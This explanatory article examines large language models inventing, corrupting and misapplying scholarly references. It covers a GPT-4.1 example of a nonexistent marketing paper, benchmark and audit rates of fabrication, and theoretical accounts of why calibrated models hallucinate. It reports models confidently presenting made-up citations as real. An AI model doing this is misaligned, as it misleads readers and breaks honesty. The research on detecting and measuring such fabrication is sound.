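# Invented references from large language models, and whether law could require their claims to be traceable to sources

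## What a reference is for, and four meanings of "provenance"

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. When a user asks for references, a model sometimes gives an author, title, journal and page numbers for a paper that does not exist. These invented references, also called hallucinated, fabricated or ghost citations, have turned up in journals, court filings and government reports. One proposed remedy is a legal duty to make a model's statements traceable to the data behind them. What that duty would require depends on what "traceable" means, and people often use the word, or its near-synonym "provenance", to mean quite different things.

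A reference is there to help a reader find the work that a sentence relies on. The University of Oulu's library guide, *Finding scientific information*, says writers should cite sources in enough detail for readers to find them and check the argument, and to credit the people whose words and ideas they borrowed. ISO (2021), the International Organization for Standardization, lists accurate details as the first principle of its standard for references, identification and retrieval as the second, and uniform presentation only as the third. FORCE11, an organisation concerned with the future of research communication, applies the same idea to datasets. It recommends that writers cite the data wherever a claim relies on it, with a lasting identifier that software can follow.

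### Answers from memory and answers from documents

A language model consists mainly of parameters, often billions of numbers that determine which words the program predicts will come next in a text. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) defines the basic kind of model by its parameters alone. Developers set the parameters by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of documents, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The next stage is post-training. For ChatGPT, Huang and Chang (2023) write in *Citation*, OpenAI trained the model further on a small, curated set of example answers and comparisons between answers. This later training shapes how the model responds, including whether it guesses or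 says it doesn't know.

Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining this model used about 4.6 trillion tokens, nearly three thousand times the 1.6 billion used in post-training.

After training, the model has no list of where anything came from, whereas a search engine keeps an index that lets it return to the page. Huang and Chang explain that training turns documents into parameters that retain no clear mapping back to individual documents, and that a single output usually reflects a great many of them. A model may still repeat a much-copied passage word for word, but without a record of its origin. When a model gives a reference from memory, it predicts the reference the same way it predicts the rest of the sentence.

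With retrieval, the system searches the web or a database while answering and adds the documents it finds to the text the model reads, without changing the model's parameters. *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications by Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes training data, which alter a model's parameters, from text supplied with a question, which does not. A retrieved document also has an address, which the system can give the user. The same model can answer with or without retrieval, and a polished reference does not show whether the model used retrieval.

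### A marketing paper that nobody wrote

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) examines what a large language model produces from memory, without search or a database. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent academic papers on RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently they bought, how often, and how much they spent (recency, frequency, monetary value), and specified the layout. The reply had every part that a reference should have, and Niimi found real counterparts for several of those parts.

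| Part | What GPT-4.1 produced | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | P. Chitturi, B. Raghunathan, R. Sciandra and J. Sikora | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, who wrote a 2007 article with Vijay Mahajan on emotions and product choice. Niimi names no counterpart for the other two |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis", by Fader, Hardie and Lee (2005) |
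| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal, in which Richard Webber published an article in 2013 |
| Year, volume and pages | 2010, volume 12, number 1, pages 1–10 | Nothing that matches |

(CLV is customer lifetime value, an estimate of what a customer will be worth to a firm over the years.)

This paper does not exist, but only someone who already knew the literature would catch the errors. The reply gives the wrong initials for both real authors. It also gives the wrong journal, since their article and the one by Fader, Hardie and Lee both appeared in the *Journal of Marketing Research*. The volume number is about right for the year, because the journal in the reply had reached volume 14 by 2013.

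A reader who looks up the reference will find a real journal but no article, so there is nothing to check. The reference credits a team of four with a paper they never wrote, and gives no credit to Fader, Hardie and Lee, whose title the model partly reproduced. It does well on ISO's third principle, uniform presentation, but fails the two that ISO ranks above it.

### Four questions about where it came from

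Asking where a reference came from is asking about its provenance. *PROV-Overview*, a World Wide Web Consortium document (Groth and Moreau, 2013), defines provenance as information about the people, things and activities involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality or reliability. The definition is sensible but very broad, because the "something" can be a dataset, a sentence in an answer, or the file that contains the answer, and it covers at least four separate questions.

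In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) use "provenance" to mean the origin of training data, together with the creators' consent and the licences that apply. This matters to authors and artists because they cannot refuse permission or ask for payment if they do not know that a developer used their work. Showing which works a developer used requires a record of the training data, which usually only the developer can supply. Sometimes even the developer cannot supply one. Longpre and colleagues describe collections that bundle hundreds of datasets and have lost information about the original sources.

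Suppose OpenAI published a complete record of GPT-4.1's training data, and it included all three real articles in the table. A reader would learn that the articles were available to the model, but not whether it drew on them for this reply. The RFM paper's absence from the list would not prove that nobody had written it. GPT-4.1's training data run only to June 2024, so the list would omit later papers and any older ones that the developer never collected. The list would also include plenty of false material that people had written and the developer had collected.

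Researchers who work on question answering usually use "provenance" to mean the document behind a particular answer. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020), a set of tests for systems that answer questions from Wikipedia, defines it as the passages that contain the evidence for an answer. On some of its measures, a system earns points only if it also finds the right page. Source attribution means showing the user which retrieved document a statement is based on. The evidence for an attribution is a log of what the system retrieved, plus the passage itself, which somebody has to compare with the statement.

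If GPT-4.1 retrieved nothing before giving the RFM reference, there is no source document to show. A company could add one afterwards, and Huang and Chang describe designs in which the model answers first and a search then looks for a source to attach. Such a search might well find the article by Fader, Hardie and Lee, which is real and on the right subject but is not the paper in the reply. The answer also did not originate in a document found afterwards. Even when retrieval comes first, a citation does not confirm that the cited document shaped the answer, as Faizan and Alharthi point out in *ProvenAI* (2026). If the document is mistaken, a faithful summary of it will be mistaken too.

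Provenance can also mean which training documents shaped a particular output. Hohensinner and colleagues use "data provenance" for this too, when they discuss tracing a generated token back through the model's parameters to the training data. The technical term for this causal relationship is influence. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish it from support in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A source corroborates an output if its content supports the output, whereas a training source contributes to an output if a model trained on everything except that source would have behaved differently.

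Their example is a model that answers a question about the diameter of the moon with "3,475 kilometers". A page giving that figure corroborates the answer whichever model produced it, and whether or not the page was in anyone's training data. Contribution depends on the particular model and its training. An output can therefore have contributors without having a corroborating source. The reference in the RFM case has no corroborating source, but it must have contributors, probably a very large number of them, since the model learned what a reference looks like from other people's reference lists.

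The table above does not establish which documents those contributors were. Niimi found the real articles by noticing the resemblance, and writes only that the reference "appears" to combine them. To know whether the 2005 article mattered, someone would have to retrain GPT-4.1 without it, and presumably without the many pages that mention it, and see whether the title still began with "RFM and CLV". Text matching, which searches the training data for shared words, does not test this. Liu and colleagues, who built a text-matching tool, warn users against reading a match as either a cause of the output or a citation for it. Experiments in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) support that caution. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the method best at finding influential training examples was not the best at finding passages that contained the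 relevant fact, though the gap narrowed as models and their training data grew.

The last meaning is the history of the text as an object: who or what made it, with which tools, and what happened to it afterwards. This is separate from training data and from sources. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a technical standard for recording this history. Its signed record, the Content Credential, accompanies an image, video or document and can state that an AI system produced it. Labels and watermarks serve a similar purpose, and all three are forms of content marking. Whoever made or edited the file has to supply the evidence, ideally at the time. Without such a record, an investigator can only judge by style, and *Who Wrote This?* (2026) argues that style alone cannot establish a document's complete history, because people sometimes write like models and heavily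 revised model text can look human.

If OpenAI had attached a valid credential to the RFM reference, the reader would have learned that GPT-4.1 produced it, but not that the cited work does not exist. GPT-4.1's correct references could carry the same credential. In the same study, it reproduced the details of some famous computer science papers perfectly, including a list of twelve authors. C2PA acknowledges that provenance information alone cannot tell anyone whether content is true. *Who Wrote This?* notes that a valid signature does not even establish that the recorded history is truthful or complete.

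These meanings are easy to confuse, especially because specialists use the same word for more than one of them. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), for example, applies "provenance" to both training datasets and generated content in one short section. A promise of "provenance" in a policy document could therefore mean a list of datasets, a link under an answer, an estimate of cause and effect, or a watermark. A company could provide any one of these in full without addressing the other three.

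Even if someone answered all four questions for the RFM reference, a reader would still have to check whether the paper exists. Niimi checked the other references in the study by searching for their titles in Google Scholar, which requires no information about the model. Source attribution comes closest to doing the job of an ordinary reference, because it gives the reader a document to open. It is also the only one of the four that provides nothing when the model has answered from memory.

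The proposed remedy is a traceability rule, a legal duty to be able to show the source of a model's individual claims. Could the law require this for answers from memory as well as for answers built on retrieved documents? In which of these senses of "source" could anyone comply?

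## Invented, corrupted and misapplied references: how often each occurs

How much a traceability rule could achieve depends partly on what goes wrong with references now. Researchers often call three different errors "hallucinated citations". An invented reference names a work that does not exist, like the paper on RFM analysis that GPT-4.1 made up. A corrupted reference names a real work but gets details wrong, such as the authors, year, journal or identifier (a code, such as a DOI, that leads to the record of one work). A miscitation correctly identifies a real work, but that work does not support the claim attached to it.

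Readers can't find the work cited in an invented reference because it doesn't exist. With a corrupted reference, they can find the work after some searching. A misapplied reference leads to a real paper, and readers will notice the problem only if they read it.

### Hard cases

To count these errors by the thousand, researchers have to turn the definitions into rules that software can apply, and their rules differ on borderline cases.

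Models often give a real title with the wrong authors. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models to supply it (*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, 2026). When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. Typically the model got the first author right and made up the others. Such a reference is corrupted rather than invented, because a search for the title will find the paper. The RFM reference, however, combined pieces of separate articles, so it did not correspond to any single work. This suggests a workable distinction in which a reference is corrupted if one existing work is recognisable behind it, and invented otherwise.

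A preprint cited as a journal article is harder to classify. Preprints are papers that authors post online, usually before peer review, and many later come out in a journal with a new date and sometimes a new title. If the journal published the paper, the reference may be correct. Otherwise, the reference is corrupted, since the preprint exists. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, might have classed such a reference as invented, because they did so whenever at least two key details, such as the venue and page numbers, matched no reliable source.

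A reference can also carry the identifier of a different paper. Topaz and colleagues saw a model give the exact title of a published study of fat tissue in heart disease, with an orthodontics paper's number from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. This is a corrupted reference, because the study exists. The same mismatch occurs in invented references, where no paper with the cited title exists. Sakai and colleagues found a 2025 conference paper citing one such title, "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback", with a link to an unrelated paper on how models encode text. Checking only that the link opened would not have revealed the problem.

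Some references are to works that no index lists. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, looked for a 2018 article on detecting malicious changes to computer chips and found it in Google Scholar only as an entry in other papers' reference lists. The journal's archive had no such article, and the volume and page numbers did not fit. But one group of researchers kept citing it, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it is an internal or restricted paper. They still counted it as a "ghost". Nobody outside that group can be certain whether the reference is invented, because absence from an index is only evidence that a work does not exist. Sometimes that evidence is very good. For another reference, Xu and colleagues searched the complete proceedings of the conference it named and found no such paper.

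A wrong title does not prove that a model was involved either. Sixteen conference papers gave the same wrong title for AugMix, a real machine-learning paper from 2020. Xu and colleagues identified the likely source as the citation button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers.

### Tests of models answering from memory

In 2023 Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, write short literature reviews on 42 topics, and checked all 636 references by hand. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Many references to real works were corrupted. The review article *AI-assisted peer review* reports substantive errors in 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's. So only about a quarter of GPT-3.5's references, and three-fifths of GPT-4's, pointed to a real work without a substantive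 error. Both models are long out of date, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

Later tests have been much larger. Naser asked ten small and mid-sized models about structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and natural language processing, and looked up 69,557 references in three databases. Naser left out the largest models and those specialised in reasoning. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for papers in 40 areas of computer science. They requested 375,440 references, extracted 331,809 in usable form, and could match only about half of those to a real title. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, ran a smaller test with closer checking. Two specialists scored 300 references on the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes, without knowing which model had produced them.

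| Test | Models | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naser | 10 small and mid-sized models | 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) | 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models released December 2024 to September 2025 | 14.23% (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 94.93% (Hunyuan-A13B) |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models released March 2023 to May 2026 | 10.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 98.4% (Ministral 3B) |
| Seifi and Seyfi | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, tested in March 2026 | 8% (DeepSeek-V3) | 50% (Grok-4) |

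Each rate is the share of references, or of responses, that the researchers classed as invented, but not all of them defined "invented" the same way.

### Why the rates differ so much

The rates vary partly because the models differ. Wherever Topaz and colleagues tested several sizes of model from one developer, the smallest gave the fewest verifiable references, and Ministral 3B, a very small model, gave none. Newer models usually do better, but not always. In Naser's test, OpenAI's small model improved from 45.3% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.4% (GPT-5-mini), while Anthropic's got worse, from 48.8% (Claude Haiku 3.5) to 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5).

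The test matters about as much. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 14.23% in Xu and colleagues' test and 28.9% in Naser's. GPT-5's rate was 50.92% in Xu and colleagues' test, over four times what Naser found for the smaller GPT-5-mini, which is the opposite of what we would expect if larger models do better. Models therefore can't be ranked reliably by taking one figure from each study.

Rates also vary by subject. The models Naser tested did best on natural language processing (26.6%), where most papers are free online, and worst on structural engineering (50.1%), where most are behind paywalls. Xu and colleagues found averages from 28.80% for computational linguistics to 80.19% for digital libraries. Within a field, models do worse on obscure topics. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on mental health in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*.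 By Naser's account, the model invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

The wording of the request also matters. Naser got a rate of 74.1% when asking for recent advances and 55.0% when asking for influential works, and all ten models did worse on recent papers. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern. Of the references that models dated 2000, 27.61% were false, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025, a year that much of the models' training data could not have covered. Naser also reports that no model offered a reference unprompted, and concludes that asking for references induces the inventions. But this result shows only that the models followed instructions, because in that part of the experiment they were told not to cite anything.

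Then there is the matching threshold, which decides how close a reference has to be to a real one before it passes. Naser scored each reference out of 100 against its best match in the databases:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

A reference needed 80 points to count as real. One with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors scores exactly 80 and passes. If the year is also wrong, it scores 60 and counts as a hallucination, even though the paper exists and can be found by its title. When Naser lowered the threshold to 65 points, the range across models shrank from 11.4%–56.8% to 9.3%–23.8%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rate halved to 14.0%.

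Most of what Naser calls hallucination is corruption. Across all ten models, 41.7% of references scored below the 80-point threshold. Of these, Naser judged 58.3% to be probably real papers and another 31% to be near misses, or garbled versions of real titles. Only 4.7% were loosely inspired by a real work, and 6.0% resembled nothing in the databases. Strictly invented references probably make up between 4.5% and 17.4% of all 69,557 references, depending on how many of the near misses can still be recognised as one particular paper. The upper figure may be slightly high, because eight of 75 references checked from the lowest-scoring group were real.

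Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so they passed any reference with a real title, even if its other details were wrong. Seifi and Seyfi reported invented references separately from real ones with errors, which is more informative. Their specialists found mistakes in 69% of GPT-5.3's references. Of all the references, 27% were invented and 42% named real papers but got something wrong, in many cases only a minor detail. A report could give either 69% or 27% for the same references, depending on whether it counted errors in references to real papers.

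The rate of invented references also depends on whether researchers divide by all requests or only by the references a model gave. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate in the test by Topaz and colleagues, 10.2% of all requests, largely because it declined 52.1% of them on the grounds that it could not supply reliable details. Declining instead of guessing is called abstention, and it is much better for a reader than a false reference. But 21.3% of the references the model did give were invented. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and invented 13.0%.

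Naser's overall average has a similar problem. At 41.7%, it is lower than the rates for both recent and influential papers, so it can't be an average of those two alone. It probably also includes prompts in which Naser gave the models a list of real papers and asked them to choose five. If so, the headline range of 11.4% to 56.8% understates the rate for models answering purely from memory. Xu and colleagues turned on online search in about half of their runs and saw no consistent effect, but the third-party service they used may not have activated it properly.

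### The newest models

The five models released in 2026 that Topaz and colleagues tested invented 35.3% of their references, compared with 55.4% for all 26 models. They got every detail right in 31.8% of references, compared with 14.9% for all models. Claude Opus 4.6 did so most often, at 54.6%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 48.1%. The test was probably harder than ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was itself an invented one that had been published, so for some of these passages there may have been no real paper to find.

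No model in these four tests is newer than May 2026. The closest thing to a later test is *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, November 2026), a benchmark that covers law instead of scholarship. *NitiBench+* put questions from decided Thai court cases to 33 models and counted citations of nonexistent statute sections. Without a search tool, only five of the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) could recall any Thai law.

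Even a low count of invented statute sections would be weak evidence about scholarly references, because a section is much easier to cite. The citation needs only the name of an Act and a number, and if the Act has several hundred sections, almost any plausible number will exist. A reference to a paper needs a title, a list of authors, a journal, a year and page numbers that all match. A model can also cite a real section that is irrelevant to the case. Even with a search tool, the best model in the benchmark scored 7.78 out of 10 for its legal answers. How often the newest models invent scholarly references has not yet been measured.

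### What reaches print

Reference errors can occur at a different rate in published work than in model output, because people choose which output to use and may check it. In the largest audit of references in published work, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Three of their four collections hold mainly preprints: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, of which they sampled 10%.

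They first searched for each title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to set aside entries that were not academic works and to repair badly extracted titles, and searched for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. The references that still had no match included invented ones, misprints and obscure works, and there were too many to sort by hand.

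Zhao and colleagues therefore did not try to say which individual references were invented. The share without a match had been fairly steady until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they treated that level as the ordinary background of errors. Whatever exceeds it they attribute to language models. If 1.0% of references had gone unmatched in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025, for example, they would estimate that models had invented 0.4% of the references in 2025. Their actual estimates for August 2025 were:

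| Collection | Share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Extending the trend from August to December gives an estimate of 146,932 invented references for 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the monthly total comes from PubMed Central, whose count was apparently scaled up from the sample.

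The method assumes that the background level stayed flat, which it may not have. Very recent works, for instance, are more likely to be missing from an index, although that was just as true in 2021. Zhao and colleagues have some independent evidence that language models are responsible, since areas of arXiv where abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more excess references (a correlation of 0.44). The estimate may also be too low, because they checked only titles and accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers consistently citing a work of that name. An invented reference that enough people had copied would therefore be counted as real.

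### Why two audits of biomedical papers disagree

Maxim Topaz, who led the test of 26 models, also led an audit of 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, which *The Lancet* published in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. The team found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented.

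Both audits show a steep rise, but they differ enormously in level. Papers in the PubMed Central sample that Zhao and colleagues used have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% works out at nearly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* figure for the last quarter of 2025 is 51.3 per 10,000 papers, about 27 times lower. (CIDRAP calls this a rate per 10,000 papers, but it must count references, because one paper in 277 would be only 36 per 10,000.)

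Most of the gap probably comes from which references the *Lancet* team checked. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) explains that the team included only those with a PubMed identifier. That left 97.1 million of 125.6 million references. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so a reference to one could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's identifier. Seifi and Seyfi's results suggest how many invented references this rule might exclude. In their test, 54.1% of invented references had no identifier at all, compared with 26.0% of the others.

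The *Lancet* team also tuned their system to avoid false accusations. They estimate that 91% of the references it flagged were invented, but they did not measure how many inventions it missed, so their count is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues count the whole increase in unmatchable titles after 2022, whatever its cause, including real titles that a model had garbled. Their estimate is probably closer to the true total, but they reached it by subtraction, so nobody can check the 146,932 references individually.

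Neither audit proves that a language model produced any particular reference. The *Lancet* audit also names paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts, as a possible cause.

Audits of computer science conferences are smaller, but people checked the suspicious references by hand. Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. They found 20 papers with an invented reference in 2024 (0.28%) and 275 in 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the last conference in the series, the figure was 3.70%. Some of these references count as corrupted under the definition used here, because of the rule about two wrong details. But Sakai and colleagues must also have missed some invented references, because they looked mainly at references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences.

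Xu and colleagues audited 56,381 papers from eight conferences on machine learning and computer security and found 603 untraceable references and 136 corrupted ones, in 1.07% of the papers. The share of papers affected each year stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then jumped to 1.61% in 2025. The earliest papers predate ChatGPT, so a good part of the 1.07% has nothing to do with ChatGPT and belongs to the background that Zhao and colleagues subtract.

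A rate per paper also looks much worse than a rate per reference. Xu and colleagues found 739 faulty references among 2.2 million, or about 0.03%.

### From half of a model's references to under 2% in print

If models answering from memory often invent a third or a half of their references, why are fewer than 2% invented in even the worst collection that Zhao and colleagues audited?

Most invented references seem to get past moderators and editors. Zhao and colleagues obtained data on 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv still get through. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they stop invented references mostly by rejecting papers for other reasons. Journals seem to do slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with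 their published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3% of those references remained. Some may be real works that the databases lack, which an author would have no reason to remove. Even so, the figure would be far lower if reviewers and copy-editors routinely checked references.

So most of the reduction has to happen before anyone submits the paper. Authors take most references from their own reading, databases, earlier papers or AI tools that search, rather than from a model's memory. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of references came from models answering from memory, that a quarter of those were invented, and that authors caught half of the invented ones. Then 0.5% of all published references would be invented, which is in the range Zhao and colleagues report.

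It is hard to know how careful authors are with references. Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers and kept 94 responses. Of the 86 who answered a question about AI tools, 75 used them for research, and 13 of those 75 admitted citing papers that an AI had suggested without reading them. Among all 94, 41.5% copied reference entries into their papers unchecked, although 86.7% said they verified their references. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. The sample was small and recruited through social media and email, and people tend to describe themselves favourably in surveys. Still, the answers are consistent with reference checking that depends almost entirely on the author.

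It also fits what Zhao and colleagues found about who misses invented references. Affected papers on arXiv had last authors with 62.1% fewer earlier publications than the last authors on comparable papers, and on SSRN the difference was 73.2%. Rates were also higher among authors working alone or in small teams. Someone who knows a field well is more likely than a newcomer to notice that a famous colleague never wrote the cited paper. Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, which makes the invented ones harder to spot.

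### Miscitation

A miscitation passes every check described so far, because the work exists and the details are right. To find one, somebody has to get the full text, work out which passage the citing author had in mind, and judge whether it supports the claim. The passage often supports only part of the claim, or a weaker version of it, and two experts may disagree. Xu and colleagues needed sixteen assistants and about a month to establish whether 2,530 suspicious references were real, and reading that many papers closely would take far longer.

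None of the four tests of scholarly references measured miscitation. Topaz and colleagues say they did not assess whether the real papers supported the passages. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a completely correct reference in 54.6% of its responses, but an unknown share of those papers may not have supported the sentence in question.

For published papers, Zhao and colleagues describe miscitation as more common than invention and harder to detect, but give no rate. The closest figure comes from the *Lancet* team, whom CIDRAP quotes as saying that systematic reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical journals. That would be about ninety times the rate of invention that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central. But it is a loose measure of miscitation, because "errors" could mean anything from a wrong page number to a claim that the cited paper contradicts. The figure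 may also be old. In their test of 26 models, Topaz and colleagues rely for this point on a 2015 review of quotation accuracy by Jergas and Baethge, which covers mistakes made before ChatGPT existed. A reliable recent rate that separates papers written with AI from the rest would be much more useful than another count of invented titles.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) quotes Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, as saying that the *Lancet* audit had picked "low-hanging fruit". He thinks the "bigger and more important problem" is AI-generated citations that are real but inaccurate, biased or incomplete, and that researchers are nowhere near being able to detect them. A model with a search engine can still produce such citations, since it can find a real page and cite it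 for a claim the page does not support.

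## Why models invent references

The same model can list a famous paper's twelve authors in the right order and then invent a paper on customer analysis. Part of the explanation is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting text well, and a model that predicts references well also tends to generate false ones, especially where real ones were rare in its training data. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but it only partly does, perhaps because most of the tests developers compete on give no credit for that answer.

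### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often a pretrained model generates falsehoods about arbitrary facts, which are facts that nobody could work out from a rule or from other facts. One of their examples is what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. Arithmetic is different, because anyone who knows the rules can check a sum they have never seen.

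Statisticians use the Good–Turing estimate to approximate the chance that the next mention of a scholarly work, in text outside a model's training data, names a work that the training data lack. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 mentions of scholarly works. Of these, 300 are the only mention of the work they name, and the other 700 are of 100 well-known works, with seven mentions each. If we remove one mention and look for the same work among the other 999, it will be missing in exactly 300 of the 1,000 possible cases, so the estimated chance is about 30%.

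A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if, on average, the facts it generates with a given probability appear that often in real text. The 400 works in the training data account for only about 70% of mentions in new text, so a calibrated model has to give about 30% of its probability to works it has never encountered. But nothing in the training data shows which unseen titles exist, and there are vastly more plausible false references than real ones, so nearly all of that 30% goes to works that do not exist.

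In its simplest form, the limit holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

rate of falsehoods ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, each of which contains at most one fact. If there are a million possible falsehoods for every true fact, the third term is only 0.0003. The last term allows for chance. With 1,000 mentions it is 0.22, which lowers the guaranteed rate for a perfectly calibrated model from 30% to about 8%. With a million mentions and the same share seen once, the guaranteed rate is about 29%. This share is a share of mentions, not works, so it is 30% in the example even though 75% of the works appear only once.

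Kalai and Vempala do not think this limit explains most invented references. Even an uncited paper usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university web pages and in several indexes, so few papers appear only once, apart from very recent ones. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must invent titles. They suggest limited capacity as another possible cause, because a model has to use the same parameters for everything else it learns.

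### Recognising a reference and producing one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave a more general account, which covers errors whatever their cause. They compare generating a text with the task of looking at a candidate text and judging whether it is valid. Applied to references, their result uses these quantities:

- **V** is the set of valid references and **E** the set of plausible but false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of references in each.
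- **err** is the probability that the model generates a reference from E.
- **err_iiv** (for "is it valid") is the error rate on a yes/no test. Half the test items come from the same source as the training data, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are random picks from E. The model's own probabilities decide the answer: a reference passes if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|.
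- **δ** is the miscalibration at that cut-off. It is the difference between how often the model generates references that pass and how often those references occur in real text.

For any pretrained model,

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Suppose a test contains 1,000 genuine references and 1,000 false ones. The model rejects all the false ones, but it also rejects 300 genuine ones because it gives them too low a probability. It is wrong on 300 of 2,000 items, so err_iiv is 0.15. If there are a thousand false references for every genuine one, |V|/|E| is 0.001. If δ is 0.02, err is at least 2 × 0.15 − 0.001 − 0.02 = 0.279, so at least 27.9% of the references the model generates are false.

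The formula follows from how the model must distribute its probability. The genuine references that failed the test make up 30% of real mentions. Since the model is miscalibrated by only 2 percentage points, it must put at least 28% of its probability on references below the cut-off. Each valid reference below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they can't exceed |V|/|E|, or 0.1%. At least 27.9% must therefore fall on false references.

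To illustrate the problem, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (2001). GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title, all plausible for a computer scientist, and dated the dissertation 2002, 2005 and 2007 respectively.

A model can do badly on the yes/no test for reasons the inequality doesn't specify. One is rarity, and Kalai and colleagues derive a version of the once-seen limit that also covers questions from users and "I don't know" answers. They prove that a calibrated model can get close to this limit, so for arbitrary facts the share seen once is roughly the lowest error rate such a model can achieve. Another reason is that the model may be poor at the task. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a model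 trained to reason step by step, counts letters reliably. For references, the weakness could be the limited capacity that Kalai and Vempala suspected. A model could fail the test on a paper that appeared fifty times in its training data if it had not retained the paper's details.

### Why invention is not inevitable

These results describe a base model, which has been through pretraining but not post-training. The once-seen limit also applies only to facts with no pattern, and references have some pattern. Unlike page numbers, a journal's volume number is usually predictable because it goes up by one each year, which may be how GPT-4.1 got the volume of its invented RFM paper about right.

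Both limits are informative only if the model is reasonably well calibrated. Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration. If the model gave too much probability to the references above the cut-off, scaling that probability down would improve its predictions, so further training should do that. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

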